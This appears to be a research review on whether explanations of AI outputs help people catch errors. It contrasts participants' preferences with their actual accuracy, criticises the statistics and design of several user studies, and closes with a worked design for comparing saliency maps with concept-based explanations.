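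With the model's explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, up from 62.5%, which accounts for 16 points of the 24-point gain. The other 8 points came from correcting its mistakes, which people did 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. The evidence for this second improvement is less secure because the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

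The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. People who saw the model's written explanations corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, 27 people solved 37.0% of these puzzles on their own, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing a written explanation or a heatmap. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation or heatmap.

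As with the system that answered questions about scanned pages, the difference probably depends on how easily people can check the explanation. LSAT readers can compare an argument with the wording of the question, while readers of a description of a visual pattern have to match it to the shapes phrase by phrase. The justifications for income and exam predictions were harder still to check, since even a sound argument about a student's study habits doesn't establish whether the student passed.

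### Finding the faulty step

A reader who suspects a wrong answer may still need to find where the reasoning failed. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out reasoning from GPT-5. They planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts and asked 50 people to identify the faulty step or say there was none. The table gives the results for four of the formats.

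| Format | Chose it as favourite | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The favourite format was much worse than plain reasoning for finding errors. Lim and colleagues also emphasise that the more structured formats caused more false alarms, but the numbers are tiny. The percentages fit 2 false alarms in 26 correct texts for plain reasoning and 5 in 24 for the series of smaller problems. That series was as popular as plain reasoning and almost as good for finding errors, so popularity was not a reliable sign of a bad format.

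The researchers also didn't test all the formats in quite the same way. For one of the three sets of problems, which asked about facts, they planted errors in only two formats, the series of smaller problems and the template. An error that is easy to see in one format may have had no exact equivalent in another.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who reported more agreement and trust detected fewer errors in flawed reasoning. People may miss errors because they already agree with the conclusion, but the study shows only a correlation, and noticing an error also gives someone a good reason to trust the model less.

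## Why preferred explanations can fail to help

Lim and colleagues found that the most popular layout for written reasoning was much worse than plain text for finding errors. Other studies that measured both opinion and performance found similar mismatches, although some are weaker evidence than they first appear.

### Similar ratings, different results

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of saliency map by people's opinions, people's success at a task and computed scores. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw one kind of map. For each of 12 classes of image, they studied three images with maps and estimated what percentage of that class the classifier labelled correctly. They also predicted which of six further images it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and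 satisfaction.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed measures on which it was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

None of the differences in satisfaction or trust was statistically significant. People given Grad-CAM explanations estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups did, but their predictions were significantly better than only the LIME group's.

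The finding on trust is weaker than the paper suggests, because its power calculation seems to be wrong. Kares and colleagues state that 174 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.175, where f is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. With three groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people times f² has to be about 9.7:

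N = 9.7 / 0.175² ≈ 317

That makes 318 people in three equal groups. With 166, the chance of detecting such an effect was only about 50%. The published confidence intervals suggest that satisfaction is unlikely to differ from that with Grad-CAM by more than a third of a point, but they don't rule out smaller differences. No participant saw more than one kind of map, and separate ratings can miss a preference that shows up when people compare maps side by side.

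The differences in performance were small too, and they may not be due to the explanation methods. The photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind the LIME maps and absent from the Guided Backpropagation maps, although everyone could see the original above each map. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether even Grad-CAM helped.

Guided Backpropagation was best on two of the three computed measures of faithfulness. This is a reason to doubt the measures, because Adebayo and colleagues had found that the method's maps barely changed when they randomised the network. Kares and colleagues also tested whether each measure predicted how well people estimated accuracy, and several of the significant results went in the unexpected direction. But each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each class, so a few unusual classes could have produced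 these results.

### When people like the explanation that hides errors

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a clearer conflict. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. It explained each answer with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people judged the food themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

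| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the food: preferred | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people judged the food themselves, most preferred the ingredient list, and 65% said they trusted that version of the AI more. But they were significantly worse at catching that version's mistakes. Each person saw only three mistakes with each kind of explanation, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

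The preferred explanation did not significantly reduce overall accuracy, because the AI was right on 75% of the plates. Based on the percentages in the table, the ingredient list would lead to higher overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about 17% of the time. But that figure depends on a three-point advantage that could easily be due to chance.

The majority's preference also reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort caused the reversal. People who predicted the AI's decisions had to study its explanations, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People who judged the food could accept the AI's advice without checking the list, and may have thought that a more complicated explanation came from a more competent system. The experiments did not test this account directly. In a small follow-up, 11 people judged the food while thinking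 aloud, and 8 of them preferred the photographs, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

### Two studies that are easy to overstate

The chess study in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* found no significant difference in satisfaction between people who received actionable explanations, placebo explanations or no explanation. An actionable explanation might say that a move "forks the king and rook with your pawn", while a placebo said that the move was the most advantageous. People also rated the two kinds of explanation about equally for explanatory power.

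On later test puzzles without help, the average scores were 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.102 after placebos and 0.110 after no explanations. The score was 1 divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds. Someone who solved a two-move puzzle without mistakes would score 0.129 by taking 30 seconds and 0.102 by taking 48. Only the difference between actionable explanations and placebos was significant, so the study doesn't establish that actionable explanations were better than no explanations.

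Even that difference is uncertain. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts because they were unfinished, had too many mistakes or took too long. About 56% of attempts remained in every group, so actionable explanations didn't help people complete more puzzles within the limits. The remaining 208 attempts came from 70 people, but the published test appears to treat them as independent.

Placebo explanations were no more satisfying than no explanation, which contradicts one of the study's starting assumptions, that almost any explanation will raise satisfaction. The researchers suspect that the messages annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

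In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to check a language model's answers to questions about short texts. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. Some people saw highlighting produced by a machine method. Others saw highlighting by humans who had given the same answer, but the researchers told them an AI had produced it. People rated the human highlighting 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than highlighting from integrated gradients, a machine method.

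People with the human highlighting judged 72% of the answers correctly, compared with 81% for integrated gradients and 79% for no explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, and each group had only 15 or 16 people. The study doesn't show that the more helpful-looking explanation made people's judgements worse, but it gives no evidence that the explanation improved them. Highlighting only the AI's answer was about as popular as the human highlighting.

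The stronger result is that, among the 106 people who saw explanations, those who trusted the AI more tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38). Ratings of helpfulness and satisfaction were also negatively correlated with performance (−0.26 and −0.25). Pafla and colleagues suggest that trust may have led people to accept wrong answers. But spotting wrong answers could also have lowered people's trust. Half the answers were wrong, so distrust was a better strategy than it would be with a more accurate model.

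### Ease of reading taken for understanding

People may like an explanation because they can take it in quickly, and may assume that it has told them what they need. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this. Twenty-six people either guessed from a profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from a biography. Each decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a model's predictions and explained their thinking aloud.

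For half of these cases, a feature explanation made with LIME showed which details or words had influenced the prediction. For the other half, people saw the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was right on 62.5% of the test cases.

| Task | No AI | Feature explanations | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

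Examples gave the best results on both tasks, but 11 people preferred the feature explanations, 10 preferred the examples and 5 had no preference. Of the 11 who preferred feature explanations, 7 did better with examples. They may have had no way of knowing this, since nobody told them which of their answers were right. With only eight cases of each kind, some of them may have done better by just one case.

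People who liked the feature explanations often said they were easier to take in. One said the coloured words helped with scanning the text, while another complained that they made people "think less". These comments show that people valued speed, but they don't prove that anyone mistook it for understanding. The food experiment gives some support to the idea that people confuse the two, since they reported understanding the AI's recommendations equally well with both kinds of explanation but caught more of its mistakes with one.

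### Overconfidence about what an explanation leaves out

A person can understand everything an explanation states and still draw a false conclusion from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each one, they judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it left open.

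For example, one explanation was a chart of how important each medical measurement was to the model overall. The chart doesn't show how much a measurement affected one particular patient's result, but a reader might easily assume that it does. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation might list two measurements that would have to change for a patient to count as low-risk, but those two aren't necessarily the most important.

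| Explanation | Understood what it stated |
|---|---|
| Plot of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% |
| Chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model's full structure | 50% |

People were much worse at recognising what an explanation left out. They did best with counterfactuals, at 39%, and the published statistical model implies roughly 20% to 27% for the other three. People who did well on questions about what the explanations stated were not significantly better at recognising what was missing.

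People who wrongly read missing information into an explanation were also more confident than people who noticed it was missing. When the explanation did state the information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. Confidence was therefore a useful sign of understanding only for what the explanation contained. In the study of agents playing Ms. Pacman, people who were very confident about an agent's goal were often wrong too.

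Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the explanations that are easiest to understand are the most misleading. The plot and the chart misled more people than the counterfactual, which was harder to understand. But the model's full structure was as hard to understand as the counterfactual, and people were not significantly better at noticing what it left out than what the plot and the chart left out. How misleading an explanation is may depend as much on what it omits as on how easy it is to read.

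### Agreement with prior belief

People may also judge an explanation by whether it gives the reason they had in mind. Pafla and colleagues call this "explanation confirmation bias" and admit noticing it in themselves. When they looked at the machine highlighting before the study, they were pleased if it marked the words they would have marked and disappointed if it didn't.

In their experiment, participants rated the human highlighting as better than that of integrated gradients, but only when the AI's answer was right. The researchers infer that people broadly agree about which words support a correct answer, and give higher ratings to explanations that mark those words. This is plausible, but they didn't ask participants which words they expected to see, and human highlighting may also have been easier to read for other reasons. Some interviews by Chen and colleagues provide more direct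 evidence. One participant liked feature explanations for showing whether the most influential factors matched "what my thought process was".

Judging an explanation by whether it gives the reasons they expect often helps people recognise bad reasons, but when the person and the model make the same mistake, the explanation looks like independent support for the person's view. Explanation methods optimised for human approval could make this worse by producing the reasons people expect.

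### Overreliance, and how people avoid it

When the model was wrong, people gave the right answer in 34 of 78 cases with examples (44%), but in only 16 of 78 with feature explanations (21%). These counts are tallied from the detailed results that Chen and colleagues published.

In 31 of the 78 cases with feature explanations, people had at first given the right answer on their own, but they kept it in only 13 of those cases. With examples, people kept 24 of 38 right answers. Examples also helped people correct mistakes they shared with the model. People corrected 10 of 40 such mistakes with examples, compared with 3 of 47 with feature explanations.

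The recordings show three ways in which people used their own intuition to override the model:

- **A strong opinion about the answer.** One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn good money, and ignored the model's prediction about one.
- **An opinion about the reasons.** Another saw that the model had picked up on the word "university" but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not a professor by occupation.
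- **Signs that the model was unreliable.** People became suspicious when the model had been wrong about similar cases.

Feature explanations interfered with the first of these. The coloured words drew people's attention before they had formed their own view, and those without a strong opinion often deferred to the model. People could also check whether a reason seemed sensible, but they found it hard to say exactly how much weight a person's age or occupation deserved. Some rejected correct predictions over such details. People with feature explanations switched to a wrong answer in 6 of the 95 cases where they and the model had both been right, compared with none of 88 such cases for people with examples.

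Examples left people freer to look at the case first and gave a much clearer warning that the model might be wrong. When the model was wrong about a case, people got the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both similar examples, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both. The warning was reliable in this study, because the model was never wrong about both examples when its prediction for the new case was right.

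The advantage may therefore have come from the true answers shown with the examples, which the feature explanations lacked. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* recommends adding this kind of outside information. People could not simply have copied the true answers, since copying the answer from the most similar case would have given only 60% to 63% accuracy. But a fairer comparison would have included the model's record on similar cases with both kinds of explanation. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that used only examples the model had got right, in which the examples had no advantage over feature explanations.

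The numbers come from 26 people who each contributed several cases, and the researchers describe their statistical analysis as exploratory. Thinking aloud may also have made people more careful than usual, in which case overreliance on feature explanations could be even more common in ordinary use.

### The case for measuring preference

In everyday use, people can ignore an explanation they dislike, so it may never help them. Buçinca and colleagues likewise expect people to ignore explanations that require too much effort, and think preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention at all. Designers may also face a trade-off. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures such as slowing people down reduced overreliance but made the system less pleasant to use. A company that looked only at performance might choose such a design and then find that people switch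 it off.

Opinion and performance also sometimes improve together. In the food experiment, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more (3.56 versus 3.17 out of 5) and were right more often (74% versus 68%) than people who saw only its advice. In the studies of the coffee-making agent and the robot that assembled screws, people had a better opinion of the explanations that helped them find the cause of a failure.

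Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a link between how explainable people found a virtual agent and how accurately they answered common-sense questions with its advice. The study tested seven kinds of explanation on 286 people, including a group that received none. People who rated the agent as more explainable answered slightly more questions correctly. The correlation was 0.15, so the ratings account for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Ratings of explainability correlated much more strongly with trust (0.56).

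Even the weak link doesn't show that better explanations improved performance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the eight groups. Participants also saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so those who were doing well may have given the agent some of the credit.

A more basic problem with the ratings was that some people evidently rate explanations favourably even when they have received none. The questionnaire had 30 items, such as whether the explanations were useful, and the total could range from 30 to 210. The group that received no explanations gave an average score of 158, well above the midpoint of 120 and above the 145 for one of the real formats, a list of probabilities. Researchers therefore need ratings from a group without explanations for comparison.

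Preference can still reflect benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. In the 2024 study, people found human highlighting more helpful than integrated gradients and finished significantly faster with it, with no significant difference in accuracy. If a larger study confirmed that accuracy was the same, the time saved would be a good reason to choose the format people preferred.

Preference is the right outcome to measure when choosing an explanation's wording, length or layout, if other tests have shown that the options work about equally well. It also matters when people can ignore a feature, although a record of how often they use it would be better evidence than a rating. Researchers should ask for preferences after people have done the real task, because the food experiment suggests that preferences can reverse when the task changes.

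For example, a bank might have two accurate explanations of why it refused customers a loan. If customers understand both equally well, the bank can reasonably use the one they prefer. But if they prefer the shorter one, and it leads more of them to think wrongly that a higher salary alone would have got them the loan, their preference is not a good reason to use it.

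## How study design changes the result

Studies of explanations reach conflicting results partly because researchers design them differently. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that had a condition without explanations, 55% found that maps helped, 70% found no effect and 30% found that maps did harm. The figures overlap because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. Studies of 20 people and of 1,000 also count equally in these percentages, so they show that all three results are common but not the size of the average effect.

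### Where saliency maps helped

How much maps helped depended heavily on the task. Müller separated tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or noticing a bias, from tasks about the image, such as identifying a bird. Maps helped more often with tasks about the AI. They mostly failed to help people classify images, whether these showed everyday objects, similar species or medical scans. However, people who were shown maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test.

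Like Colin and colleagues, Müller points out that a map shows only where the model found its evidence, so it helps when knowing the location is enough to solve the task. The location is enough when the evidence is snow in the background, but not when the task is to guess someone's exact age from a photograph, because people presumably know to look at the wrinkles but can't turn them into a number of years. Two studies can therefore give the same instructions and test different things, as the husky and fox experiments did.

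The effect of saliency maps also depended on whether the AI was right. They helped people judge the AI mainly when it was wrong, because they could show that it relied on something odd, but they helped people judge the image only when the AI was right. In one medical study, the maps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present but led them to see disease in normal images.

Averaging over right and wrong outputs can hide the fact that an explanation helps people when the AI is right and misleads them when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on 90% of the examples in the study, the average gain is 8 points. If it is right on half of them, the average gain is zero.

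The choice of explanation method influenced results less than Müller expected. Different methods produced different results in 53% of the studies, but 79% of the studies varied the method and few varied the task, so there were many more chances to find a difference between methods than between tasks. Even distorted maps often reduced performance only slightly. For example, people guessed ages from faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones.

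Müller argues that a map's quality can't matter if the task doesn't depend on location. In a simulated quality inspection, where people had to find something in the image, misplaced highlights made them perform worse than no highlights. Many studies may also have been too weak to detect differences between methods. Müller did not exclude any studies for poor methodology, and only 53% of them reported a statistical analysis of performance.

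Müller calls the evidence that maps help people detect bias the most consistent, but it has gaps too. The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues had no group without maps, and in the original husky experiment the explanations always came second.

### What newer reviews add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies. It averages their results, giving more weight to more precise ones. In all the studies, people made their own classification decisions, so the analysis does not cover tasks in which people predict a model's output. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual scores vary.

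People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the prediction alone (0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these gains are about 8 points and 1.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

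Even the overall gain of 0.09 over the prediction alone may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based partly on whether researchers had assigned people to groups at random. The gain averaged 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only four studies had a high risk, so the trend is uncertain, but without them the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

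Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. The gain was 0.11 for explanations that mark or weight parts of the input, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. This fits Müller's finding about methods, although the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are too wide to rule out a moderate difference.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reached a somewhat different view in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies with clinicians. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts improved both opinions and performance, while maps had a less clear effect on decisions than on opinions. However, the reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile" and rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. A few small studies could produce this pattern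 by chance.

### A comparison that is too easy to beat

Haag's two averages show how much the result depends on the comparison condition. Researchers who compare people given both a prediction and an explanation with people given no help attribute the prediction's effect to the explanation.

Random guessing is an even weaker comparison. HIVE used it when asking people to pick the correct prediction from four. Müller points out that the options had labels like "class 1", so only the explanations distinguished them. Almost any information would have beaten guessing. Even so, in each of the four studies Müller lists that used this comparison, people with maps did no better than chance in at least one condition.

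A badly chosen task can also hide an effect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts, but explanations helped little when people judged the sentiment of texts. The reanalysis suggests that this was unsurprising, because the sentiment explanations contained hardly any useful information that people lacked. Researchers who had used only the sentiment task might have wrongly concluded that explanations don't help.

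### Hand-picked failures and repeated cases

Researchers who pick failures by hand can determine the result without meaning to. Müller cites an experiment in which maps made people's performance worse when the classifier had confused similar-looking things or relied on the background, but made no difference when the image had the wrong label or the classifier had named another object in the picture. Colin and colleagues would have reported a clear success if they had tested only the huskies, and a clear failure if they had tested only the foxes.

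Another problem is that showing people the same cases twice makes it harder to isolate the effect of explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of skin lesions with an AI's prediction, and then the same images with explanations added. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or less than half an extra image diagnosed correctly per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the lesions a second time.

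In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants looked at 18 faces and decided whether each person had one of five genetic syndromes or none. They then saw every face again, one group with the AI's prediction and the other with the prediction and an explanation. Both groups had a second look, so a difference in how much they improved should be due to the explanation.

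*CoAX* (2026) tested each person in two of three conditions, in separate sessions. It never put the condition without explanations second, because people might still use what they had learned from the explanations. This prevents one kind of carryover, but people who started without explanations already had some practice by the time they saw them. Haag excluded every study that tested the same people with several kinds of support, also because of carryover.

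### The wrong participants, or participants who aren't paying attention

At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used lay people, and only 9% used experts on the kind of image shown. Suh and colleagues criticise papers that tested students when the intended users were pilots, doctors or security specialists, and found others that used only two or three experts. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged predictions about breast cancer.

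Testing an explanation on lay people can make it look more harmful than it would be to experts. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts.

Technical training doesn't always keep people from trusting an explanation too much. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people three robots that took identical actions. One gave reasons for its actions, one only described them, and one displayed the numbers that determined them. People with and without a background in AI trusted the numbers more than they should have, and those with the background did so more. A developer who tests an explanation on colleagues could easily misjudge how its users will read it.

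Online workers may also not pay attention. More than a third of the Mechanical Turk workers that Colin and colleagues recruited failed the study's checks. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) kept 316 of the 320 people it recruited on another marketplace, Prolific, where it required an approval rating of at least 95% and paid $24.40 an hour. The two studies used different checks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but careful recruitment probably helped.

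Participants who ignore the explanations dilute any effect the explanations have. But excluding them can bias the result if researchers check whether participants are paying attention after showing them the explanation, because people confused by the explanation may fail the check. Researchers should therefore do as much of the checking as possible before they assign people to groups.

Workers who paste the questions into a chatbot are harder to catch, because a chatbot can pass many attention checks. Their answers could also make explanations look more useful to people than they are. In the study by Hong and Roth, language models gained far more from explanations than people did. If one participant in five had used a chatbot that gained 15 points, the average gain would have risen from 2 points to 4.6. Researchers can check for this by having some participants do the task under supervision.

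### Testing one's own tool and choosing what to report

In about half the publications Müller reviewed, the user study accompanied a new technique. Standard saliency maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. All the maps designed for a particular application, such as recognising faces, beat the standard ones. Müller notes that researchers often design such studies to showcase a new method. The new methods may be better, since many give people more information, but their developers also chose the task, the images and how to display the rival method.

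Participants, too, may want the new method to do better. According to Suh et al., many papers don't disclose participants' relationship to the authors. Colleagues and students of the developers may well guess which explanation is supposed to be better.

The more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely they are to find a favourable one by chance. If an explanation has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Without a standard set of questions, researchers can also more easily choose which questions to report after seeing the answers. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that most healthcare studies used their own questionnaires, and that almost none reused questions from an earlier study.

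Sometimes a favourable result isn't statistically significant. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI agent that gave spoken explanations, written explanations or none. Explanations did not improve final performance, so the paper emphasises how fast scores improved. Scores rose by 11.2 points per session with spoken explanations, 8.0 with written ones and 4.6 with none. The paper calls the difference between spoken and written explanations "systematic", but its p-value is 0.313. If the two formats were equally good, almost a third of such studies would still show a gap at least that large. The gap between spoken explanations and none is more promising, but with 12 people in each group its p-value would be about 0.055.

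Researchers can avoid the temptation to choose their main outcome or analysis after seeing the results by publishing both choices before they collect data, as Baer and colleagues did. Publishing a plan is still so uncommon in some fields that Haag did not mark a study down if the lack of one was its only problem.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Suppose each person makes one diagnosis, and the success rate is *a* in one group and *b* in the other, with an average of *p*. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

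n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

For a rise from 50% to 70%, this gives

n = (1.96 × √0.48 + 0.842 × √0.46)² / 0.2² ≈ 93

The table also shows the approximate power of much smaller studies.

| Rise in diagnostic success | People needed per group | Power with 10 per group | Power with 20 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 388 | 7% | 10% |
| 50% to 70% | 93 | 14% | 25% |
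| 50% to 80% | 39 | 28% | 51% |
| 50% to 90% | 20 | 50% | 81% |

Many studies are far too small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey that found a median sample of 20 people in user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. The healthcare studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues averaged 34.5 people. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged the small sample as a limitation. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of 128 papers did not report the number of participants.

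A study with two groups of ten people would miss a rise from 50% to 70% about six times out of seven. Finding "no significant difference" is therefore almost no evidence that an explanation doesn't help. Significant results from such a small study are also misleading. The observed difference has to be at least 40 points to reach significance, so a real gain of 20 points is significant only when the measured gain is at least twice the real one.

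Small studies can detect very large effects. The study of the coffee-making agent had groups of only 33 and 37 people, but in one of its cases explanations raised diagnostic success by 53 points. A single study would need about 1,940 people per group to detect the gain of 0.09 standard deviations that Haag calculated. Asking each person for several diagnoses reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

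*Explanation Navigator* planned its sample size better than most studies do, calculating that it needed 53 people in each of six groups to detect a "medium" effect. But "medium" is a statistical convention that doesn't indicate whether the difference would matter in practice. It is better to base the calculation on the smallest gain that would justify using the explanation.

When researchers cannot find enough specialists, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend a thorough qualitative study, because interviewing or observing a few experts can be more informative than running a statistical test on data from so few people.

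### A complete design for comparing two methods

Suppose researchers want to know whether saliency maps or concept-based explanations are better for finding faults in image classifiers.

The researchers plant a different fault in each of 24 classifiers and train 12 more without faults. Half the faults make the classifier depend on something with a location in the image, such as snow or a caption. The rest make it depend on something without one, such as brightness. Including both kinds is fairer than using only snow, which would favour saliency maps. The researchers confirm that every fault affects the outputs, and run a pilot to check that people without explanations find the cause about half the time. They then randomly draw six right and six wrong outputs from each classifier before anyone has seen the explanations.

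After a short training session and a quiz, the researchers randomly assign people to three groups. All the groups see the same images and outputs. One group sees nothing else, one also sees maps, and one also sees concept-based explanations. Each person examines six faulty classifiers and three sound ones, with five minutes for each. They decide whether anything is wrong and describe the cause in their own words. Two markers then compare the answers with the planted faults, without knowing which group each person was in.

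Each participant sees six faulty classifiers, and for two of them the explanations come from another classifier with a different fault. For example, the classifier may rely on snow while the map shown as its explanation marks a caption in the same picture. The researchers rotate these cases so that every faulty classifier appears with both genuine and wrong explanations. A participant who only copies what the explanation shows (a form of answer leakage) will succeed with the genuine explanations and fail with the wrong ones. The researchers tell participants about the deception afterwards.

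The researchers measure preference after the last diagnosis by showing participants both kinds of explanation side by side for two new classifiers. Participants choose the one they would rather use to find faults, or say that they see no difference. The researchers report the choices separately for each group, because people may favour the format they have just used.

**Sample size.** The researchers decide that a gain of less than 10 points would be too small to matter. The table gives 388 people per group for that difference, but comparing three groups requires three tests, and running each at 1.67% instead of 5% raises the number to 517. Each person makes four diagnoses with genuine explanations. If those answers have a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information as about 2.1 independent answers, so 246 people per group are enough, or 738 in total. Paying them all for an hour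 at the rate in *Explanation Navigator* would cost about $18,000. If only a gain of 20 points mattered, 60 people per group would be enough. Both figures ignore differences between classifiers, so it would be wise to recruit more.

The researchers publish their analysis plan before the study starts. The main outcome is the share of correct diagnoses with genuine explanations, compared with the share for the same classifiers in the group that sees no explanations. Running out of time counts as a failure, and the analysis includes everyone who passed the quiz. The plan also lists secondary outcomes: success with wrong explanations, false alarms on sound classifiers, time and preference. The researchers publish all of these, whatever the results. They calculate margins of error with a bootstrap over both people and classifiers.

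With 246 people per group, the margin of error on a difference is about 6 points, or somewhat more if the classifiers vary a lot. If people with maps do no better than people without explanations, the study can rule out a gain of 10 points. The worst result for maps would be no worthwhile gain on faults that have a location, where maps should work best. For concept-based explanations, it would be no worthwhile gain on faults like brightness, which a map can't locate but a concept could describe.

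Wrong explanations would also count against either method if they pushed diagnostic success more than 10 points below the level without explanations, because users can't tell in advance which explanations are faithful. A high preference rate would not make up for failing these tests. If most people preferred maps but found more faults with concepts, the researchers should recommend concepts and work on making them easier to read.
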